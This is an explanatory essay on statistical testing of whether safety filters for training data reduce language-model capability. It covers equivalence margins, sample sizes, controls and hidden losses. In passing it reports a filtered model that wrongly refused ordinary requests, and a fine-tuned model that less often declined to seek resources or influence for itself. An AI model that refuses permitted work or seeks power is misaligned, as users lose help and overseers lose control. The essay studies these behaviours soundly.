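No benchmark can show that a filter caused no loss at all. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that researchers could confirm a difference of exactly zero only by measuring an entire population, which for a language model would mean every question anyone might ask it. But a developer can show that any loss is probably smaller than a stated size. If that size is too small to matter, "no meaningful loss" is a fair description. Showing that a loss is this small requires a different test from those used to detect a significant drop.

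### Why "no significant drop" is a weak claim

McNemar's test assumes that two models are equally good unless the results strongly contradict this, and a small set of problems rarely produces results that strong. Suppose a filter lowers a model's true score by four percentage points on problems like HumanEval's, and the filtered model and its control get different results on 10% of them. The test would miss the loss more than half the time with all 164 HumanEval problems, and more than three-quarters of the time with 50. A developer who uses fewer problems is therefore more likely to report no significant drop when the loss is real.

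Medical researchers have often mistaken the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% used an appropriate test with a limit set in advance.

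"No observed degradation" can be an even weaker claim, since it doesn't imply any statistical test. O'Brien and colleagues use this phrase about abilities unrelated to their filter's target. Elsewhere they call their filtered models' general capabilities "unaffected" and the effects on them "minor". "Minor" seems the most accurate of the three, since the model trained with the strict filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU.

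### Testing against a margin

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ by at least a set margin, the largest loss that the developer will treat as unimportant. The developer chooses this margin before anyone sees the results. To claim that nothing was lost, the developer needs enough evidence to reject the assumption, which is harder to get from a small test.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which Lakens (2017) explains in the primer *Equivalence Tests*. One test tries to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other tries to rule out a gain as large as the margin, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the loss lies entirely inside the margin:

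loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

loss − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

A non-inferiority test uses only the first of these conditions. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power. This test usually suits a safety filter, because making a model better at mathematics is no reason to reject the filter. The two-sided test suits a claim that the filter changes nothing, or a check that two training setups give the same results.

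Significance and non-inferiority are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented examples with a margin of two points.

| Measured loss (points) | Standard error | 90% interval for the loss | Significant loss? | Loss smaller than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.5 | no | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | yes | no |
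| 0.0 | 2.5 | −4.1 to 4.1 | no | not shown |

The one-point loss is real but too small to matter by the developer's own standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports similar results for four of 12 models. Their scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which was within the ten-point margin.

In the last row, equal scores tell us very little because the test was too small. This seems to be the most common outcome. Singh collected published question-by-question results for compressed models and their originals. In 1,398 comparisons from an older public leaderboard, 4.9% showed equivalence within two points, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69% showed neither. In 309 comparisons of newer models compressed by one company, the corresponding shares were 17.2%, 6.1% and 78%.

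### How many questions a claim needs

Singh gives a formula for planning a test:

questions needed = (2.4865 × √d ÷ margin)²

Here d is the disagreement rate, and both d and the margin are proportions. The number 2.4865 is the sum of 1.6449, for the 5% level, and 0.8416, for an 80% chance of passing if the true loss is zero. The formula comes from rearranging the one for the smallest detectable loss and replacing the loss with the margin.

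On MMLU, the median disagreement rate in Singh's data was 14%. A two-point margin therefore requires:

(2.4865 × √0.14 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 2,164 questions

Halving the margin from two points to one quadruples the number of questions required, to 8,656. MMLU has enough questions for either margin, but HumanEval has only 164. Singh has no measured disagreement rate for HumanEval. If we assume the two models disagree on 10% of its questions, the smallest margin it can support is 2.4865 × √(0.10 ÷ 164), or about six points. At 25%, the smallest margin would be nearly ten points.

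These numbers fit a non-inferiority test better than the two-sided procedure for which Singh presents them as requirements. With 2,164 questions, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of passing, so both pass only about 60% of the time. The formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* allows for this by dividing the risk of failure between the two tests. By that formula, an equivalence claim needs about 3,000 questions for a two-point margin and 12,000 for a one-point margin.

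The requirement of 2,164 questions also assumes that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is one point and the margin is two, the difference to detect is only one point, and the developer needs 8,656 questions. A filter whose true loss is close to the margin will probably fail the test however many questions the developer can obtain.

The same arithmetic shows how strong a conclusion the published scores of Li and colleagues can support. For LARF's least favourable result on each test, the table shows the largest loss that the result does not rule out, at two assumed disagreement rates. Li and colleagues used only the 500-question test split of PubMedQA.

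| Test | Measured loss (points) | Loss not ruled out, 10% disagreement | Loss not ruled out, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Llama 3) | 0.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PubMedQA (Qwen2.5) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| MATH (Qwen2.5) | 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Only the MATH result supports a claim of less than one point lost, and only if the models disagreed on few enough problems.

For answers graded on a scale, the standard deviation of the difference in grades replaces √d. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a judge model rate answers from 1 to 7 and measured a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Singh's formula then gives about 49 prompts for a margin of 0.3 points on that scale. Kaplan used 220 across five subjects. If developers can agree on what 0.3 points means, they don't need a very large set of open-ended questions.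 This is useful because these filters tend to remove long answers.

A claim about the filter itself, rather than just one pair of finished models, also has to account for variation between training runs. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the 90% interval extends 0.9 points on either side of the measured difference. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the figure for the self-trained Gemma model on GSM8K, it extends 2.1 points. Meeting a one-point margin would then require more runs, even if the benchmark had unlimited questions.

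### What published claims leave out

Singh audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. The claims came from papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the audit's inclusion rules. None of the other 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the share of the original score that the compressed model kept. None of the 16 released question-by-question results for the tests its claim relied on, though three released them for other tests.

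Test size was less of a problem. Five sources reported too little for Singh to assess. Of the other 11, ten used enough questions for a two-point margin. The last used 1,838 questions when the formula called for 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if its models disagreed slightly less often than Singh assumed. Most of these developers had probably tested enough to make a proper claim, if they had set a margin and published the details.

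Singh's audit covers only claims about compression, not data filters, and it isn't a representative sample even of those. But none of the five lines in the reporting standard that Singh draws from it depends on how the two models came to differ, so the standard can be applied to filters too. A developer who tested a filter on GSM8K would typically report that the score went from 70.0% to 69.5%. The table shows what the standard would add, again with invented figures.

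| Line of the standard | Report for the filter |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | 2.5 points, fixed before training |
| Run the paired test at that margin | The 90% interval for the loss ends at 1.9 points, so the filter passes |
| Report disagreement beside the net difference | The filtered model lost 69 questions and gained 63: 10% disagreement, net loss 0.5 points |
| Compare the sample size with the requirement | 1,319 questions; 990 needed |
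| Release per-question results | A file with both models' result on each question |

None of this requires more testing, because the original run already contains all the information.

The disagreement rate belongs in the report because a small net difference can hide a lot of change. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the median disagreement rate was 12% and the median difference in score was 2.2 points, a ratio of about five. In the invented example, the ratio is about 22. With the per-question results, a reader could check whether the 69 lost questions have something in common.

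A report on a filter should also give the number of training runs and identify the comparison model. A model that is non-inferior to a random-removal control may still be inferior to one trained on all the data. Even for compression, one run can mislead. Singh compared two methods that each use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher.

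### Who should choose the margin?

For medical trials, *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises setting the margin below the lower confidence limit for the standard treatment's benefit over a placebo. Otherwise, a new treatment could pass despite being no better than a placebo. For a fine-tuning filter, the model before fine-tuning corresponds to the placebo. If fine-tuning on all the data raises a score by three points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, a filter that removes the entire gain could pass with a two-point margin.

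The next decision is how much of the gain to give up. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends a smaller margin for more serious outcomes and says the choice should reflect the new treatment's other benefits. By that reasoning, a filter's safety benefit should influence its margin. Zhang and colleagues' DataShield lowered an attack success rate from 61.75% to 32.5%, which might justify losing a point or two of capability. LARF lowered the rate by less than a point on mathematical data, which would justify hardly any loss.

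Developers should settle all of this before testing because a small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route text to specialised parts of the network. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the models' loss (the prediction error), and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. *Through the looking glass* describes how some medical investigators work out the largest trial they can afford and then justify a margin that suits it. A developer who has only HumanEval could do the same by declaring that a six-point difference doesn't matter.

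The people who choose the margin may not be the ones affected by the loss. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* suggests having a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers choose it. This seems to work poorly in practice. In *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, a survey of people who run such trials, respondents were unsure whether their margins reflected patients' views. Filters have a similar problem. A company that fine-tunes models for customers takes much of the blame if a model gives dangerous answers, so it has reason to accept a capability loss in exchange for safety. A customer who uses the model to explain treatments to patients may find a two-point loss on medical explanations unacceptable, even if the average over all skills hasn't changed.

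One solution is to set a separate margin for each skill and involve the people who rely on that skill in choosing it. Another is to publish the interval and let readers apply their own margins. Kaplan does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes behaviour. When a comparison shows no change, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so readers can see how large a change the comparison could have missed.

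Setting a separate margin for each benchmark makes the overall claim harder to establish. To say that nothing important was lost on any of ten benchmarks, a developer needs the filter to pass all ten tests. Holm's correction isn't necessary, because a filter that damaged a skill would still have to pass the test of that skill. But if the tests are independent and a harmless filter has an 80% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. The developer needs more questions per benchmark, or fewer and better-chosen benchmarks.

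Losses within the margin can also add up. If a developer replaces a filter three times and compares each version only with the one before, a two-point margin could allow a total loss of almost six points. Comparing every version with the same unfiltered baseline prevents this.

### Would the tests have noticed a loss?

An equivalence test guards against a benchmark with too few questions, but it can still pass a harmful filter if the questions can't reveal the damage. If both models answer everything correctly, the confidence interval for the difference in their scores has zero width, and the filter passes at any margin. The filter also passes if the benchmark doesn't test the skill it damaged. Medical statisticians call a study's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity.

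A positive control checks whether the benchmarks can detect a loss by including a model with a known defect. To test a filter for mathematical data, a developer could remove most of the long worked solutions, fine-tune another model on the rest, and run the same benchmarks. If the scores don't fall, these benchmarks can't show that the filter preserved the model's ability to carry out long chains of reasoning. This takes only one more fine-tuning run and one more round of tests.

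Kaplan's study of faster ways to run models included two such controls. Both skipped some of a model's layers, and in earlier measurements they had lowered answer quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on the seven-point scale. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but measured each as about twice as large as before. Kaplan attributes this to a different way of sampling answers and to the harder problems that were added. Kaplan lists safety filtering among the changes the same method could apply to.

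A benchmark that can detect a 20-point drop may still miss a two-point one, so the most useful control has a defect that causes a drop close to the margin. The routing experiment in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* has a control of about the right size. One router's loss differed by 0.033 from the lowest loss among the others, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The model therefore fails at a margin of 0.03, as it should. It would have passed at 0.05, the widest margin the study considered, so that margin is too generous.

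Several controls of increasing strength give more information than one. In the study of behaviour after fine-tuning, Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. A developer could similarly replace 10%, 25% and 50% of the worked solutions with unrelated examples. The results would show how sensitive the tests are. For example, they might detect the loss of half the solutions but not the loss of a tenth.

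A null test checks for the opposite error, finding a difference where none exists. Kaplan had an unmodified model answer each prompt twice and compared the judge's ratings of the two sets of answers. The average difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08, so the judge had no systematic preference. Another null test used a speedup method that in theory leaves the distribution of a model's answers unchanged. It uncovered two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

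For a data filter, the natural null test compares two random-removal controls, trained with different seeds and different random subsets. Both are otherwise trained the same way, so neither should be better on average. If their scores differ by more than the margin, the developer can't certify the filter from a single run. The pair also gives a baseline for the disagreement rate, and only disagreement above that baseline is evidence that the filter changed anything. At a temperature of 0.7, Kaplan's unmodified model got nine of 40 difficult problems right on one attempt and wrong on the other. Kübler and colleagues also note that answers often flip between right and wrong even when nobody has altered the model.

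A developer can check the statistics before training any models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes simulating a study's main measurement twice, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. A developer could simulate results in which the filter lowers capability scores by exactly two points, and check that the filter passes a test with a two-point margin no more than 5% of the time.

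Even a test that passes all these checks supports a claim only for the settings it used. When a Qwen model trained on data that was 75% harmful reasoned before answering, Kaplan's behavioural tests detected no change. The share of responses in which it declined to seek extra resources or influence for itself was 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on harmless data, with an interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. With reasoning switched off, the share was 30 points lower. The experiment measured behaviour, not capability, but a filter's effect on mathematics could also depend on whether the model reasons first. A developer should therefore test every reasoning setting that customers can choose.

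## Which losses would the usual benchmarks miss?

The usual benchmarks are most likely to miss a decline in long, open-ended writing. Fine-tuning filters tend to discard answers of this kind, while most benchmarks score a short answer, a program or a final number. Li and colleagues tested LARF on HumanEval, PubMedQA and MATH. A model could keep its score on all three and still become much worse at writing long answers, such as the reflection on parenting that Zhang and colleagues' method rated among the riskiest examples.

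This mismatch is a reason to look for a loss, but it doesn't show that one exists. The table separates skills where experiments have found a loss from skills where one is only suspected.

| Skill | Why a filter might damage it | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long explanations | The filter removes long answers | Small losses in judged comparisons after fine-tuning |
| Brainstorming | It is common among the removed examples | None yet |
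| Advice on sensitive subjects | A frank answer resembles compliance with a harmful request | None yet in trained models |
| Learning when to refuse | The model has seen less of the subject it should refuse | One pretraining experiment |
| Minority dialects and text about minorities | Toxicity classifiers flag such text more often | Experiments on small models from 2021 |
| Recognising toxic text | The model has seen less of it | Several pretraining experiments |
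| Languages other than English | The filter may misjudge them | None yet |

### Explanations, ideas and advice

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing long explanations directly. In their comparisons on SlimOrca, with GPT-4o as the judge, they found losses of 0.4 to 2.8 points. But SlimOrca mixes many kinds of instruction, and if only a few call for a long explanation, a large loss on those would barely change the average.

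None of the fine-tuning studies described so far scored brainstorming separately. A model fine-tuned on filtered data would probably still have the ideas from pretraining, but it might stop after four when the user wanted 20. The developer could easily check this by asking each model for 20 ideas on each of 50 subjects and having people count the distinct, usable ones.

Advice on sensitive subjects is at risk for a different reason. LARF and Zhang's DataShield give high scores to answers that resemble compliance with a harmful request. Frank answers about drug doses or hiding money from an abusive partner probably resemble such compliance more than most answers do. XSTest might show that a model fine-tuned on filtered data now refuses such questions, but it wouldn't show that the model answers them with two vague sentences and a suggestion to see a professional.

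Some evidence suggests that filters flag useful advice. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by pretraining filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails, which are models such as Llama Guard that check text while a system is in use. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. One such sentence, which a toxicity classifier had flagged, described how someone scrapes a wart to examine it. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the percentages may not hold for everything that filters flag. The study didn't involve training any models, so it doesn't show whether removing such sentences makes a model's advice worse.

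### A loss that appears only after further training

Rathi and Radford found a problem that their benchmarks had missed. They took 1.8-billion-parameter models, pretrained with different filters for medical text and then trained to chat, and fine-tuned them to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary Alpaca requests normally. A model that learned the intended rule would refuse new health questions and answer everything else. They ran the fine-tuning with three random seeds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

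The result depended heavily on the filter. One model was trained on text in which a placeholder replaced each medical token. It refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model pretrained without whole medical documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Before this extra training, the document-filtered model had shown no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions outside medicine, and its answers to Alpaca prompts had been at most slightly worse.

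How often the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests also depended on the form of refusal it was taught. It rarely refused them when Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence. A simple classifier that read the filtered models' hidden states also separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as one that read the unfiltered model's. The document-filtered model therefore seems to have kept the distinction between medical and non-medical text but failed to use it when writing a refusal.

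Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained on filtered data can learn the simple rule of refusing whatever looks unfamiliar. Document filtering may make this rule harder to learn because medical words still appear in the documents it keeps. A developer would also struggle to make the filtered models refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology, or the reverse, because the models had trouble distinguishing text about the two subjects.

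A fine-tuning filter removes far less text than a pretraining filter and may have no such effect. A developer can check by training the filtered model and its random-removal control on the same small extra task and comparing how well each learns it.

### Dialects and text about minorities

The best-documented hidden losses come from toxicity filters on pretraining data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a web corpus whose creators had deleted every page containing a word on a list of swear words and sexual terms. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a statistical model inferred each document's dialect from its wording.

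Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing the documents with the highest toxicity scores. Their strictest threshold kept only 22% of the documents. Filtering increased the loss (the prediction error) on every kind of text they tried, but the loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. It also rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors, which the unfiltered model had predicted equally well. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted these best.

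An ordinary check of writing quality would have missed this. Human raters found differences of at most 4% in whether the models' output was comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt. The LAMBADA score fell from 50.1% to 34.9% with the strictest filter, but it doesn't show whose language the model had become worse at predicting.

Welbl and colleagues report no control in which documents were removed at random, so the smaller dataset may have caused some of the uneven damage. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African American English, and any large cut might hurt performance on such a rare dialect more than on a common one.

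One method that Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) is closer to a fine-tuning filter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 only on comments labelled non-toxic. Its perplexity rose more on harmless tweets that were in African American English, or that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on harmless tweets in White-aligned English. They attribute this to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so models trained on the labels learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity.

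These models are small and old, but filters are still biased. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies described in them. The strategies reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups even less well represented. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. Every sentence in this comparison had already been flagged by at least one pretraining filter, so the rates for ordinary text are probably much lower. The gaps still matter for fine-tuning because developers can use Llama Guard to filter fine-tuning data too.

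Safety filters may not be the main cause of poor coverage, however. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open pretraining corpora, but quality filters also shape those corpora. To test which filter is responsible, *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, compares a small model's prediction error on each slang term with the scores that filters gave to sentences containing the term. The error did not correlate significantly with toxicity scores, but it was higher for terms whose sentences had low quality scores. A developer measuring the capability losses from a safety filter should therefore apply the same quality filter to both models' training data.

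All these experiments used English. Filters could easily have uneven effects in other languages. LARF and Zhang's DataShield compare answers with a small set of reference answers. If those are all in English, an answer in Swahili may get a high or low risk score partly because of its language. A developer with a multilingual dataset can check for this before training by calculating the share of examples the filter removes in each language.

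### Recognising toxic text

A model trained on fewer examples of abuse may also be worse at recognising it, which matters to a company that wants to use the model to moderate a forum. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between recognising toxic text and generating less of it. It also reports that fine-tuning could reduce the effects of pretraining data choices but not eliminate them. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the strictest filter lowered the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.73 for a toxicity classifier built on the model's hidden states.

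In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text instead of removing it. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan text were consistently better at recognising toxic statements. A moderate amount also raised the MMLU score, though this could be partly because those models trained on more text overall.

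The 4chan text made the models more toxic but easier to correct. When it made up 10% of the training data, the toxicity score on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, rose from 41.4 to 49.5. A mild adjustment to the model's hidden states during generation then lowered the score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for a model trained only on clean text with the same adjustment.

This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, in which removing medical tokens made the model easier to control. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, while abuse often consists of ordinary words, so to recognise it the model must learn how people use those words.

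A filter for openly harmful fine-tuning data could cause a similar loss if it discards labelled examples of abuse that were meant to teach moderation. HumanEval, PubMedQA and MATH wouldn't reveal this loss.

### Choosing a filter by its test scores

A benchmark suite becomes less informative once the developer has used it to choose the filter. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 mathematics solutions and 5,000 pieces of advice, and the developer tries two filters that each remove 2,000 examples. The first removes 1,000 of each kind and lowers the MATH score by two points. The second removes 200 solutions and 1,800 pieces of advice, and the score doesn't change. If the suite doesn't test advice, the developer will choose the second filter, even if it does more damage overall.

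The same thing can happen gradually. Each time the developer adjusts a threshold to bring a score back up, any remaining loss becomes more likely to be in a skill the suite doesn't cover.

Choosing the filter version with the highest score also overstates how well that version preserves capability. Suppose ten versions of a filter do equal damage, and their measured scores vary by noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average, which is enough to hide a typical loss.

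The developer should therefore hold some tests back until the filter is final and then run them once. These tests need to cover different skills, because new MATH problems would correct the exaggerated score but wouldn't show that the model had become worse at giving advice. Rathi and Radford avoided the problem by setting their threshold where their classifier was most accurate on labelled text, without using the trained models' benchmark scores.

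In the 4chan experiment, anyone who saw only the ToxiGen result would have expected too large a drop in toxicity on a second test. Li, Chen and colleagues chose 10% toxic text because it gave the best result on ToxiGen. With the mild adjustment, this model scored 20 points lower for toxicity on ToxiGen than the model trained on clean text. On Real Toxicity Prompts, which they hadn't used to choose the percentage, it scored less than five points lower. They compared only six mixtures, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the two tests rather than from choosing the mixture by its ToxiGen score.

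### Why the developer doesn't have to test everything

The developer of a filter knows exactly which examples it removed, so they can look for losses mainly in the skills those examples taught. Any change to the training data, not just filtering, could harm a skill that nobody thought to measure, so it would be unreasonable to demand a test of every skill.

The model may also have learned the skill already. Llama 3 could write about parenting before anyone fine-tuned it on Dolly, so removing a Dolly example on the subject may do no harm. This argument is convincing for general knowledge and common kinds of writing, but weaker for a company's own procedures, which may appear nowhere in the pretraining data, and for habits such as answer length and tone, which fine-tuning can easily change.

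Before fine-tuning, testing the model on questions like the removed examples shows whether those examples could have improved it. Even if they couldn't, the filtered model still needs testing, because fine-tuning on mostly short answers could weaken a skill the model already had.

### An audit of the removed examples

A first step is to examine what the filter removed, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. They took a random sample of 100,000 documents that C4's word list had excluded and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who documents a filtered web corpus also describe what the filter excluded.

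A fine-tuning dataset is small enough for the developer to inspect directly, by reading a random sample of the removed examples and a sample of the kept ones for comparison. A sample of 300 removed examples has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given kind that makes up 1% of the removed data, but it can easily miss rarer kinds. If the filter removed 2,000 examples, including the only three that explain a certain type of refund, the sample would have a 39% chance of including any of those three. A program could help by listing the removed examples that have no close match among the kept ones. One person could also read all 2,000 in about 17 hours, at half a minute each.

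At least two people should then mark which examples are harmless. Stranisci and colleagues asked their readers what harm might follow from keeping a text and what harm might follow from removing it, and both questions are useful here. Their two readers agreed 85% of the time on whether to remove a text. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both wanted to keep most texts and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

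kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.46 implies chance agreement of about 72%, so a third reader should settle the disagreements, preferably someone who knows the subject or belongs to the group the text describes.

Some harmless examples have little training value. One that Zhang and colleagues' method rated among the riskiest is a request for quick ways to lose all one's money. The answer begins with an unrelated passage about an executive order and then recommends roulette. The readers should mark faulty examples like this separately, since removing them may improve the model.

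The developer should next write new questions of the same kinds as the harmless, useful examples the filter removed. Reusing the removed examples would give the all-data model an unfair advantage, because it trained on them and may remember the answers. The developer should also include questions that resemble the kept examples, to distinguish a loss in one kind of task from a general decline. If graders are as consistent as the judge in Kaplan's experiment, about 50 questions of each kind are enough for a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

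Graders then compare answers from the filtered model, its random-removal control and the all-data model, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. Their instructions should be specific to the task. Raters in Welbl and colleagues' experiment found the filtered models' text less toxic but otherwise little different, though the only other qualities they judged were comprehensibility, grammar and consistency. For advice, graders should check whether the answer is correct and whether it omits anything the person needs to know. Because graders may prefer longer answers, the developer should also compare the results for pairs of similar length.

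A measurement of loss on held-out text can supplement these judgments. Before training, the developer sets aside 1,000 random examples and scores them with the filter, which would have removed about 200 of them at the usual threshold. After training, the developer calculates the filtered model's loss minus the control's on each group:

extra loss = difference on examples the filter would remove − difference on examples it would keep

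Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter raised the loss, compared with their unfiltered model, by 0.90 on the most toxic documents and 0.17 on the least toxic, so the most toxic documents had an extra loss of 0.73.

A large rise in loss may reflect only a change in style, and a small rise doesn't prove that the model kept the skill. Suppose a filter makes a model 100 times less likely to produce any given 100-token text about women. The model would hardly ever write about women unprompted, but its loss on such a text would rise by only ln(100) ÷ 100, or 0.046 per token, about 2% of a typical loss of 2.4. Welbl and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind for filters that screen a model's output, and they warn that training filters raise a similar concern.

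The audit also depends on the readers recognising what an example teaches. The new questions may be too easy to reveal a loss, and a positive control can check for this. If the developer changes the filter because of the results, those questions become part of the suite used to choose it, so the final filter needs to be tested on new ones.

Some losses have no obvious connection to the removed text. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the filter removed medical documents, and the model later refused ordinary requests. An audit would have led the developer to write medical questions, and perhaps some about biology. The developer would have found the problem only by training the model further and then testing it on requests unrelated to medicine.
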